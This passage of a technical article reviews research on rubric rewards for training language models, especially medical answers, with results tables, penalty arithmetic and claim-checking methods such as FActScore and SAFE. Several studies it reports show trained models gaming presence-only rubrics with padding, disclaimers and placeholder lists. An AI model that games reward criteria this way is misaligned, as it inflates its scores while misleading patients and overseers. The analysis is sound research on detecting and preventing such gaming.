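In the medical run with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. These percentages are from the paper's main text. An appendix table excludes ties and reports majority votes on the remaining 432 of 500 prompts, where the figures are 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those 432 prompts, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answer with the rubric and the original model's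 answer without it.

When they judged without the rubric, the three models also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

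Only completeness improved, which presence criteria reward most directly. Conciseness fell by far the most, so the lower overall rating does not mainly reflect false claims.

Overall quality fell less with the strong judge. In medicine, it fell by about 1 point with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively. But even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original version.

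*Eat Your Precision* reports a similar reversal. A model trained only on rubric coverage beat its untrained version in 10.6% of comparisons on RubricHub's medical prompts and in 22.1% on HealthBench.

### More errors, but not a higher error rate

The trained model's answers averaged 5,778 characters, almost three times the original model's average of 2,086. The next table shows how often each model met the different kinds of criteria in the medical rubrics.

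| Kind of criterion | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Topic mention | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Enumeration | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific assertion | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Verified correctness | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Constraint | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

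The model improved most on disclaimers, which are easy to add, and much less on specific assertions, which require the right fact. Its performance on absence criteria barely changed overall, although it did slightly better on those requiring no incorrect statements.

Mahmoud and colleagues then took answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training, extracted the claims and checked them. Hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which can hide a link between the two, so the researchers measured each value relative to the average for the same prompt. The table gives the correlations with the share of criteria met.

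| | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria met | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence criteria met | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, largely because they contained more claims overall. A typical claim was no more likely to be wrong. The correlation between presence criteria met and incorrect claims was also fairly weak, at 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

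A constant error rate is still bad for faithfulness. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent. The probability that an answer with *n* claims contains no error is then

$$(1-0.02)^n$$

This gives a 67% chance that an answer with 20 claims is faithful and a 36% chance for one with 50, although claim precision is 98% on average in both cases. A patient who acts on everything in the longer answer will act on one mistake on average, compared with 0.4 for the shorter one.

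Longer answers may also explain part of the drop in factual correctness. On the judges' scale, a 5 means one or two minor errors and a 3 means three or four incorrect claims. The scale is based on the number of errors, not the share of claims that are wrong, so a longer answer can get a lower rating even if its error rate stays the same.

### Instructions, single runs and other fields

The instructions for judging without a rubric favoured the original model's short answers. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but with different instructions, the 78.4% might have been considerably lower.

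Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per combination of field, judge and model size, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They also acknowledge that their correlations do not prove that presence criteria caused the decline. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on rubrics with different shares of absence criteria.

The researchers also tested the trained model on HealthBench prompts, where its overall rating fell by only 0.24. They suggest that the effects are smaller because HealthBench has more absence criteria. That could explain the results that depend on the rubric, but not the smaller drop in the overall rating, because the model had trained on the other rubrics and the judges gave this rating without seeing any rubric.

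*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a broader test, with three training runs in each of four fields. It trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of criteria, then had two judges choose, without a rubric, between the trained and untrained models. The judges' instructions covered usefulness, relevance, fit to the user's circumstances and unnecessary length. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

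| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained model in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed completely in science. Training on rubrics therefore doesn't always make answers worse, and the evidence that it makes them worse is strongest in medicine.

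### Dropping random criteria

One proposed remedy keeps the same criteria but varies which ones count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable. The idea is that a superficial trick for satisfying one criterion no longer earns reward every time.

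The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated it with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. The next table shows averages over steps 400 to 600. "Over-credited" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

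| Benchmark | Dropout | Stronger judge's score | Over-credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | none | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA | none | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA | 50% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout helped mostly by slowing the decline after the peak. The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout (31.5% and 31.2% on HealthBench Hard, 69.8% and 67.5% on ResearchQA). A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge could therefore get much of the benefit without dropout by stopping training near the peak. Almost every setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

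Redundant criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the 8B model's scores by a further 0.8 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.5 on ResearchQA.

Dropout addresses judge exploitation but does not add the penalties the rubric lacks. Answer U meets all four criteria in the trial rubric, so it also gets full marks on any subset of them.

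### Protocol-level rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline in medicine to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing the most important decision with easy points elsewhere. In one emergency case, the trained model's answer did not mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters in.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause naming a fault that forfeits all the group's points.

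The trial rubric shows how the two parts differ. Suppose one 5-point group contains the 8 mmHg and 12-week figures, and another contains dizziness and the age limit.

| Version of the rubric | Answer F | Answer U | Answer P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Two groups | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Two groups, the first failing if the summary claims a benefit the trial did not measure | 10 | 5 | 5 |

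Grouping alone increases the penalty for omissions, so the faithful Answer P falls further behind Answer U. Only the failure clause penalises the false claim about strokes.

The experiment measured coverage with HealthBench's own criteria. It measured "appropriateness" with criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs for each trained version.

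| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Limiting the length of answers made them 42% shorter but barely helped. Changing how the criteria combine recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The removal was also incomplete, because the program deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording.

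This is good evidence that the weighted sum contributes to the problem, but it doesn't show that missing penalties are harmless. Appropriateness is mostly about whether the answer gets the important decision right, not whether all its claims are true. A separate test in the same study supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how many points the reward changed.

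| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the rewards by about 1 point, so only larger changes are informative. With grouping, a mere mention no longer earned a reward, but the needless test clearly lowered the reward only under ProRubric, which has failure clauses.

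ProRubric therefore addresses missing penalties to the extent that its failure clauses list the right faults. Its model still did much worse on appropriateness than before training. Its answers also grew from 3,000 characters to about 9,800, because the points for different groups still add up.

### Finding the missing penalties

Another approach is to look for faults that a rubric misses and add criteria for them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this before training. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a defect, and another confirms that the defect matters. A third revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the defective response now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

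In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital, so the response got full marks until the system added a check for the continent. Answer U would expose the gap in the trial rubric in the same way.

Rubrics generated directly from the question chose the better of two responses 70.1% of the time. This rose to 71.7% when a model only described possible defects, and to 77.1% with the full method, in which the model wrote an actual response. The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small models, and their method gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These comparisons measured general answer quality, so they don't show how many false claims the training prevented.

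*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for faults during training instead. The reward came from a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, rather than from a rubric. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses and could propose a penalty for a bad habit that the reward seemed to encourage. A judge then checked every new response for the listed habits and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each one it found.

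Without penalties, about 60% of replies in a clinical counselling task eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story in a creative writing task contained the word "galactic". Adding penalties raised the average score near the end of training from 3.39 to 3.84 on a counselling benchmark and from 56.0 to 60.8 on a creative writing benchmark.

The researchers also retrained the preference model on about 15,000 pairs that illustrated the habits they had found. Training against the new version produced mostly different habits, and benchmark scores fell again.

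This method adds missing penalties only after a fault has appeared, and a proposed penalty needs evidence from responses to at least two prompts. It could detect a pattern of invented benefits in trial summaries, but would probably miss a single false claim about strokes. Its success with a preference model doesn't show how well it would work with a rubric.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a research model, used rubric rewards with criteria that changed during training, because a fixed rubric does not adapt to new behaviour. *EvoRubric* (2026) includes negative criteria. A model proposes new criteria during training, a check rejects invalid ones, and the system can keep the accepted ones for later steps. A false claim that loses no points early in training can then lose points later if the system writes a criterion for it and the judge applies that criterion correctly.

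## Adding criteria that penalise errors

A rubric writer can add a missing penalty before training exposes the gap. For example, the trial rubric could include a criterion that deducts points from any summary claiming a benefit the trial did not measure. Answer U would then lose points for its sentence about strokes. Many rubric writers still leave penalties out, sometimes for good reasons.

### The case for leaving penalties out

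Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list the expected content of a summary but not every error it could contain. For example, a criterion that penalises the claim that a drug prevents strokes does not penalise the claim that it is safe in pregnancy.

A judge can also check for an expected fact more consistently than for an error. It has to find only one passage to decide whether a summary gives the 12 weeks, but it has to check every claimed benefit to apply the penalty. If it doesn't have the report, it also has to rely on its own knowledge, which differs from model to model. When Farrow and colleagues had three models grade the same answers, the models differed most visibly on generic criteria.

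A mistaken penalty can lower a score more than a mistaken presence verdict. Answer F loses 2 points if the judge overlooks the 12 weeks, but 5 points, half its score, if the judge wrongly applies a 5-point penalty.

Penalties also make a score harder to interpret. On the original trial rubric, 5 out of 10 means the summary contains half of the expected content by weight. Once the rubric has a 5-point penalty, the same score can also mean the summary contains all of the expected content and a false claim.

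These reasons justify publishing a positive-only score labelled as coverage, but they only weakly support using it as an overall grade, because without penalties a response loses no points for false claims.

### Pitfalls and negative items

The most direct option is to penalise specific errors the rubric's author expects. Gunjal and colleagues had language models include "pitfall" criteria when writing rubrics. These criteria name frequent or high-risk mistakes. Their medical collection has 20,215 pitfalls for 20,166 questions, about one per question. In training, avoiding a pitfall earned 0.9 points, compared with 1.0 for meeting an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one.

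Models trained with the full rubrics and models trained without the pitfalls both scored 37.2% on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a useful pitfall has to anticipate a model's most common or most critical failures, which often requires human intuition and expertise.

One of their published examples, about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis, supports this. The pitfall applies if the answer recommends only the full calculated dose and does not mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast. Adding a sentence about those risks avoids the pitfall, so it mostly penalises an omission. Their science example, however, targets the false belief that a constant meant for ionic compounds determines how well boric acid dissolves.

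HealthBench may also have been unable to show a benefit. About three-quarters of its points are for presence criteria, and it misses most planted errors, so a model that had learned to make fewer false claims might not have scored higher.

Human experts wrote the penalties in ResearchRubrics, by Sharma and colleagues. For each task, one expert drafted the task and its rubric, a second reviewed them and a third made final changes. The penalty weights range from −1, for a minor tangent or weakness of style, to −5, for an error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning.

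Their experiments also suggest how to word a penalty. Adding short examples to the criteria raised the agreement between judges and human graders by 1 to 3 points out of 100, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22 points. The experiment covered all kinds of criteria, but adding short examples and avoiding model-written expansions seems sensible for penalties too. The trial rubric's new line could read "Claims a benefit the trial did not measure (e.g. fewer strokes)".

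That line would not catch U's wrong figure for dizziness, but adding the 6% to the existing criterion would. Penalties are more useful for catching additions, because there is no presence criterion to make stricter.

### One criterion against all false statements

An author who can't predict the errors can write a single general criterion, such as "Makes a claim that the trial report does not support". A judge given the report could use this criterion to catch both of U's errors and errors nobody predicted.

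Criteria that penalise errors are useful. In Farrow and colleagues' MedHallu experiment, the generic criteria on factual accuracy and adherence to guidelines contributed most to separating right answers from wrong ones, while those on relevance and completeness contributed little. But HealthBench's generic criteria performed barely better than chance on the planted errors.

A yes-or-no criterion also deducts the same number of points for one false claim as for ten, and long answers nearly always contain at least one. At the 2% error rate of the earlier example, a research report with 200 claims has only a 1.8% chance of containing no error. A perfect judge would penalise almost every such report by the same amount, which wouldn't help to tell them apart. The general criterion therefore suits short answers, such as a trial summary.

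The criterion's weight also matters. In the training rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues, criteria on overall correctness accounted for 3.6% of the points. At the same share of the trial rubric's points, the criterion would be worth less than half a point, and U would still score higher than P.

### How many points a false claim should cost

Suppose the penalty for claiming an unmeasured benefit is *w* points. Answer U earns 10 points and loses *w*, while the faithful but incomplete Answer P keeps its 8. U falls below P only if

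$$10 - w < 8, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 2$$

A 1-point penalty leaves U ahead of P by 9 to 8, and a 2-point penalty produces a tie. To rank U below P, the penalty must exceed the 2 points that P lost for leaving out the 12 weeks. If a faithful summary left out both the 12 weeks and the age limit, which together carry 5 points, the penalty would have to exceed 5 to rank U below it.

The weight of an error criterion determines how many omissions count as much as one false claim, so someone who knows the subject has to set it. A doctor might well prefer a summary with half the content to one that invents a claim of protection against strokes.

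The calculation so far assumes a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge notices a real violation with probability *s* and wrongly finds one in a faithful summary with probability *f*. If it makes no other mistakes, the average scores are 10 − *sw* for U and 8 − *fw* for P, so U falls below P on average only if

$$w > \frac{2}{s-f}$$

With *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 4 points instead of 2. If the judge flags faithful summaries as often as false ones, no penalty is large enough.

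Raising *w* also makes each wrongly applied penalty larger. With *w* = 5 and *f* = 0.1, one faithful summary in ten loses 5 points it should have kept. These mistakes lower the average over a large benchmark by a predictable amount, but they are serious for a single answer. It is usually better to make the penalty easier to judge than to make it larger.

### Two ways to divide the points

There are two common ways to calculate a score from a rubric that includes penalties. HealthBench and ResearchRubrics subtract the penalties that apply from the points earned, then divide by the total positive points available. The formula from Mahmoud and colleagues instead gives credit for each penalty a response avoids and divides by the total of all points, counting penalties as positive. The pitfall criteria used by Gunjal and colleagues work the same way.

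The table shows both versions for the trial rubric with a 5-point penalty. It adds a blank answer.

| | Positive points | Penalty | Divided by the 10 positive points | Avoided penalty credited, divided by all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer P | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Answer U | 10 | −5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Blank answer | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Both formulas rank the answers in the same order, but their scores are not comparable. Answer U scores 0.50 under one and 0.67 under the other, and a blank answer gets a third of the points under the second formula because it makes no false claims.

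The two scores are closely related. If *N* is the total of the positive points, *D* the total of the possible penalties and *A* the score under the first formula, then the score *B* under the second is

$$B = \frac{N\,A + D}{N + D}$$

For any one rubric, *B* rises whenever *A* does, so choosing between them can't change the order of the answers to that question. It can change the order of models on a whole benchmark, because differences between answers shrink more on questions with many penalty points. In the invented example below, both questions have 10 positive points, but the first has 5 penalty points and the second has 30.

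| | First question, *A* | Second question, *A* | Mean of *A* | First question, *B* | Second question, *B* | Mean of *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.60 | 0.90 | **0.75** | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Model Y | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | **0.88** |

Model X wins under the first formula and Model Y under the second. The second formula in effect gives less influence to the questions for which the author foresaw the most errors, which the author is unlikely to have intended.

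### Clipping at zero

Under the first formula, a score can be negative. If a summary meets only the 3-point criterion on blood pressure and also makes the claim about preventing strokes, it scores (3 − 5) / 10, or −0.2. Benchmarks usually replace negative scores with zero, either for each answer or only for the final mean.

Clipping each answer's score at 0 hides any further errors once the score reaches 0. Suppose the trial rubric had three different 5-point penalties. A summary with full coverage would score 10 points with no errors, 5 with one and 0 with two. A third error would bring the total to −5, but clipping would raise it back to 0. In training, a model would therefore get no more reward for making two of these errors than for making all three.

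The choice can also reverse a ranking, as in this invented example with two answers from each model.

| | First answer | Second answer | Mean after clipping each answer | Mean, clipped only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1.0 | −0.5 | **0.50** | 0.25 |
| Model D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.40** |

Model C gives one perfect answer and one that scores below zero. Clipping each answer's score at zero gives the second answer the same score as an empty one.

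If the penalties are meant to find dangerous answers, it makes more sense to follow HealthBench and clip only the mean score than to clip each answer's score at zero. Clipping each score does have the advantage that one disastrous answer, or one bad mistake by the judge, can't cancel out several good answers.

### Error rates and total scores in NPCBench

Penalties also allow a benchmark to report the share of answers that contain a listed error, alongside the score. *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 30 models. It covers nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, and includes 103 consultation questions based on 42 patients. The rubrics contain 1,069 positive requirements and 657 descriptions of errors, so more than a third of the criteria are penalties. An answer can earn up to 10 points. It loses 2 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one,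 but cannot score below zero.

The table gives the results for seven of the models. Each error column shows the share of answers with at least one error of that kind.

| Model | Score | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58.4 | 14.6% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.8 | 12.6% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.5 | 15.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.2 | 24.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.8 | 19.4% | 50.5% |
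| Baichuan-M2-32B | 38.8 | 17.5% | 58.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 3.2 | 59.2% | 92.2% |

Across all 30 models, the correlation between the score and the rate of major errors is about −0.96, so models with high scores made far fewer major errors. This is partly automatic because errors lower the score, but the deductions are too small to explain most of it. If each answer had at most one error of each kind, and clipping had no effect, GPT-5.1 would have lost about 7 points out of 100 and Lingshu-7B about 21, a difference of about 14 points. Their scores actually differ by 55 points, so most of the gap must come from missing content. Models that omit more content evidently also make more errors.

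That makes the score a good guide to error rates when models differ greatly in ability, but a poor one when they are close. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B are 0.6 points apart, but Qwen made major errors in almost twice as many answers. Baichuan-M2-32B scored 8.4 points lower than Qwen and still made major errors less often. Each major error takes 20 points off a score out of 100, so the difference between major errors in 12.6% and 24.3% of answers changes the average by only about 2.3 points, which a little more coverage can offset. Anyone choosing between similar models should therefore look at the error rates as well as the score.

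These results also show clipping. On the eight questions about children, three of the models averaged 0.0. Since no answer can score below zero, all eight answers from each of these models must have scored 0, and the scores can't show which model gave the most dangerous advice.

The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is another source of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues compared it with physicians on 1,013 verdicts covering 54 responses. The judge agreed 85.8% of the time when the physicians said that a criterion did not hold, but only 51.8% of the time when they said that it did, whether the criterion described good content or an error. Missing good content lowers a response's score, while missing an error lets the response avoid a deduction.

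These two figures don't separate requirements from errors. If they applied to the penalty in the trial rubric, *s* would be 0.518 and *f* would be 0.142, and the penalty would have to exceed 5.3 points for U to score below P on average. NPCBench sets its major penalty at 2 out of 10.

### Charging for length

Another option is to make every additional sentence cost something, as OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench does. If *s* is a response's score between 0 and 1 and ℓ its length in characters, the adjusted score is

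$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

For HealthBench Professional, *c* is 0.0000294. A response of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the limit and loses 0.0706, or about 7 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, *c* is 0.0000784, so the same response would lose about 19 points.

Penalising length addresses a real problem. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI tended to score higher, even though the rubrics' penalties also cover verbosity. The correlations between length and score were between 0.24 and 0.28. They think much of this reflects additional information rather than padding. But longer answers also tend to contain more errors, so a penalty that keeps answers short should reduce false claims.

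The charge is too small to remove the incentive to guess, however. At the HealthBench Professional rate, a claim of 100 characters costs 0.00294. If an unmet criterion is worth 2 points out of 10, meeting it adds 0.2 to the score. The claim is worth adding as long as its chance of meeting the criterion is greater than

$$\frac{0.00294}{0.2} \approx 1.5\%$$

A model could add 60 such claims to meet one criterion and still come out ahead.

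The length adjustment also penalises true and false sentences alike, and it barely penalises distortions, because changing "6%" to "under 1%" adds only six characters. It is therefore a reasonable correction for padding but a very weak penalty for errors.

### Writing known errors into the rubric

Farrow and colleagues tested how much penalties can help under favourable conditions. They turned each type of error they had planted into a rubric criterion and applied the new criteria to some of the HealthBench answers. The table compares the detection rates they highlight with their earlier results for the original rubrics.

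| Error type | Errors detected with the added criterion | Pairs where the original rubric favoured the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.6% | 18.8% |
| Over-triage | 86.4% | 46.6% |
| Treatment error | 61.8% | 60.5% |

The two columns measure slightly different things on different sets of answers, so small differences between them mean little. The improvement is very large for invented evidence, but there may have been none for treatment errors. To recognise a wrong treatment, a judge has to identify the right one, and a criterion that names only the type of error doesn't specify it.

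The high rate for invented evidence came with false alarms. The judge often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. Its training data presumably didn't cover these studies, so it had trouble distinguishing them from invented ones.

Even a moderate rate of false alarms can produce more wrong deductions than correct ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers cite an invented study and 90 cite a real one. A judge that catches 90% of the inventions and wrongly flags 20% of the real studies makes 9 correct deductions and 18 wrong ones. The 20% is an assumption, chosen only for the arithmetic. A model trained on such a penalty could learn to avoid recent research, which is often what a patient or doctor most needs.

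The conditions were favourable because the added criteria described exactly the errors that the researchers had planted. Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the errors in advance, so penalties catch only those that someone foresaw. If the author of the trial rubric adds the 5-point penalty for unmeasured benefits and adds the 6% figure to the criterion on dizziness, Answer U drops from 10 points to 3. But a summary that meets every criterion and gives the number of adults who took part as 2,400, ten times the true number, still scores 10 out of 10.

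## Checking every claim in the response and combining the result with coverage

A check that starts from the response could catch the figure of 2,400 participants even though nobody foresaw it. To measure claim precision, a model splits the response into claims and looks for evidence on each one. Claim precision doesn't measure omissions, so it complements coverage but can't replace it.

### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

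Most claim-by-claim checkers build on two methods. *FActScore* (2023) introduced the first, which breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A judge then compares each fact with a knowledge source. If *A* is the set of atomic facts in response *y* and *C* is the knowledge source, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

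A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. Facts are a better unit than sentences because a sentence can be partly right. For example, "Dizziness led under 1% of patients to stop the drug" is right about the dizziness but wrong about the percentage.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that the method assumes that every fact has equal weight, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. Equal weights are a serious limitation in medicine, where an invented claim of protection against strokes would count as much as a misspelt hospital name.

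SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind published in 2024, replaced the fixed source with web searches. It also rewrites claims with vague references, such as "it lowers the risk", so that each makes sense alone, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE was an improvement because FActScore's way of extracting facts suits only biographies. But other researchers have found that SAFE's relevance check removes many claims it could have verified. If SAFE dropped the stroke claim, that claim would not lower Answer U's score.

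Later methods mostly change which claims to check and how to find evidence. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two of them, VeriScore and FaStFact. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, since long answers also contain material that no source could confirm. FaStFact skips the search for claims it can already judge with confidence. For the rest, it reads longer passages because search snippets often contain too little information. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores the evidence, so five claims about one drug do not require five separate searches.

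FActScore and SAFE, the two original methods, are still in use. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran both with GPT-5.4, whereas SAFE originally used GPT-3.5. A result from either method is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the model used, just as a rubric score is without the name of the judge.

### The three summaries again

Answer U makes six claims:

| Claim in Answer U | Does the trial report support it? |
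|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell 8 mmHg more on the drug | Yes |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | Yes |
| Dizziness led some patients to stop | Yes |
| Under 1% of patients stopped for this reason | No |
| Nobody over 75 took part | Yes |
| The drug prevents strokes | No |

Four of the six have support, so U's claim precision is 0.67. Every claim in F and P has support. A common way to combine precision with coverage is their harmonic mean, known as the F1 score:

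$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

| | Coverage | Claim precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer U | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Answer P | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The faithful but incomplete P now ranks above U, reversing the rubric's order. Unlike a penalty, the claim check did not require anyone to think of strokes in advance.

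But U's precision of 0.67 depends on how the checker splits the text. *DeepFact* (2026) gives one verdict per sentence. If U had four sentences, with the 8 mmHg and the 12 weeks in the first, two of the four would have support, so its precision would fall to 0.50 and its F1 to 0.67. Splitting methods can differ far more on long answers. Farrow and colleagues got about 36 claims per medical answer from one method and 170 from another, so precision figures from different checkers are not comparable.

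A response can also raise its score by adding true statements without correcting its false ones. If U added five correct details from the trial report, nine of its 11 claims would be supported and its F1 would rise to 0.90, just above P's, but the same two errors would remain. It is therefore worth reporting the number of unsupported claims as well as their share.

### Claim precision alone rewards saying little

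A summary that consists only of "Nobody over 75 took part" has perfect claim precision. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can raise its score by declining to answer or stating fewer facts. Measuring this effect requires a complete list of the facts an answer should contain, which rarely exists for open-ended questions.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses such a list, drawn from Formula 1 timing data. The data cover 157 races and show when each driver changed tyres, which tyres they used and whether an attempt to overtake through a well-timed pit stop worked. A program derived the relevant facts for 7,253 strategic decisions from these data. Six models then explained a sample of the decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, using only the data in the prompt. Recall in this table is the share of the relevant facts that a model stated correctly.

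| Model | English: precision | Recall | F1 | Portuguese: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
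| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision but stated fewer than half of the relevant facts and came last by F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first despite having the lowest precision. This reversal is the paper's headline result, but it holds only for Portuguese, where Grok's F1 was just 0.04 below the second-place model's. In English and Spanish, the most precise model came second by F1.

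Precision varied little across the models. In English it ranged from 0.82 to 0.90, while recall ranged from 0.42 to 0.84. A reader who saw only the precision figures would think the models were about equally good. The English figures for Grok and DeepSeek exclude 71 inputs that a content filter blocked, so their exact positions are less certain.

Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, where each record lists the temperature, wind, chance of rain and state of the sky. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models (0.864) but the highest F1, because its recall was 0.850 and no other model's recall exceeded 0.51.

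Asking for more facts did not reliably help. Average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when five models were asked to state every supportable fact about a race. Most of the fall came from Grok, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Part of this unexpected drop might be a measurement error. Santillana warns that failed calls to the claim extractor can count as zero coverage, a problem that reversed one ranking until a rerun.

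Claim-by-claim checking also misses errors in any claim that the checker doesn't extract. This checker extracted only certain types of claim, such as pit laps and finishing positions. One model invented the name of a driver's teammate and a swing in the title fight, but received a perfect precision score because the checker didn't look for either type of claim.

### GAMUT and the case for measuring completeness

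Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) write in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* that research on the factuality of long answers has concentrated on precision. Their benchmark, GAMUT, measures completeness instead. It has 1,813 questions, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it, about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each question has about 15 checks, which the researchers sort into three levels of importance.

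Many GAMUT checks allow for several good answers. If the rubric lists seven dishes that use an ingredient, the main check may require any two of them, and smaller checks give credit for each additional one. Naming a valid dish that isn't on the list doesn't change the score.

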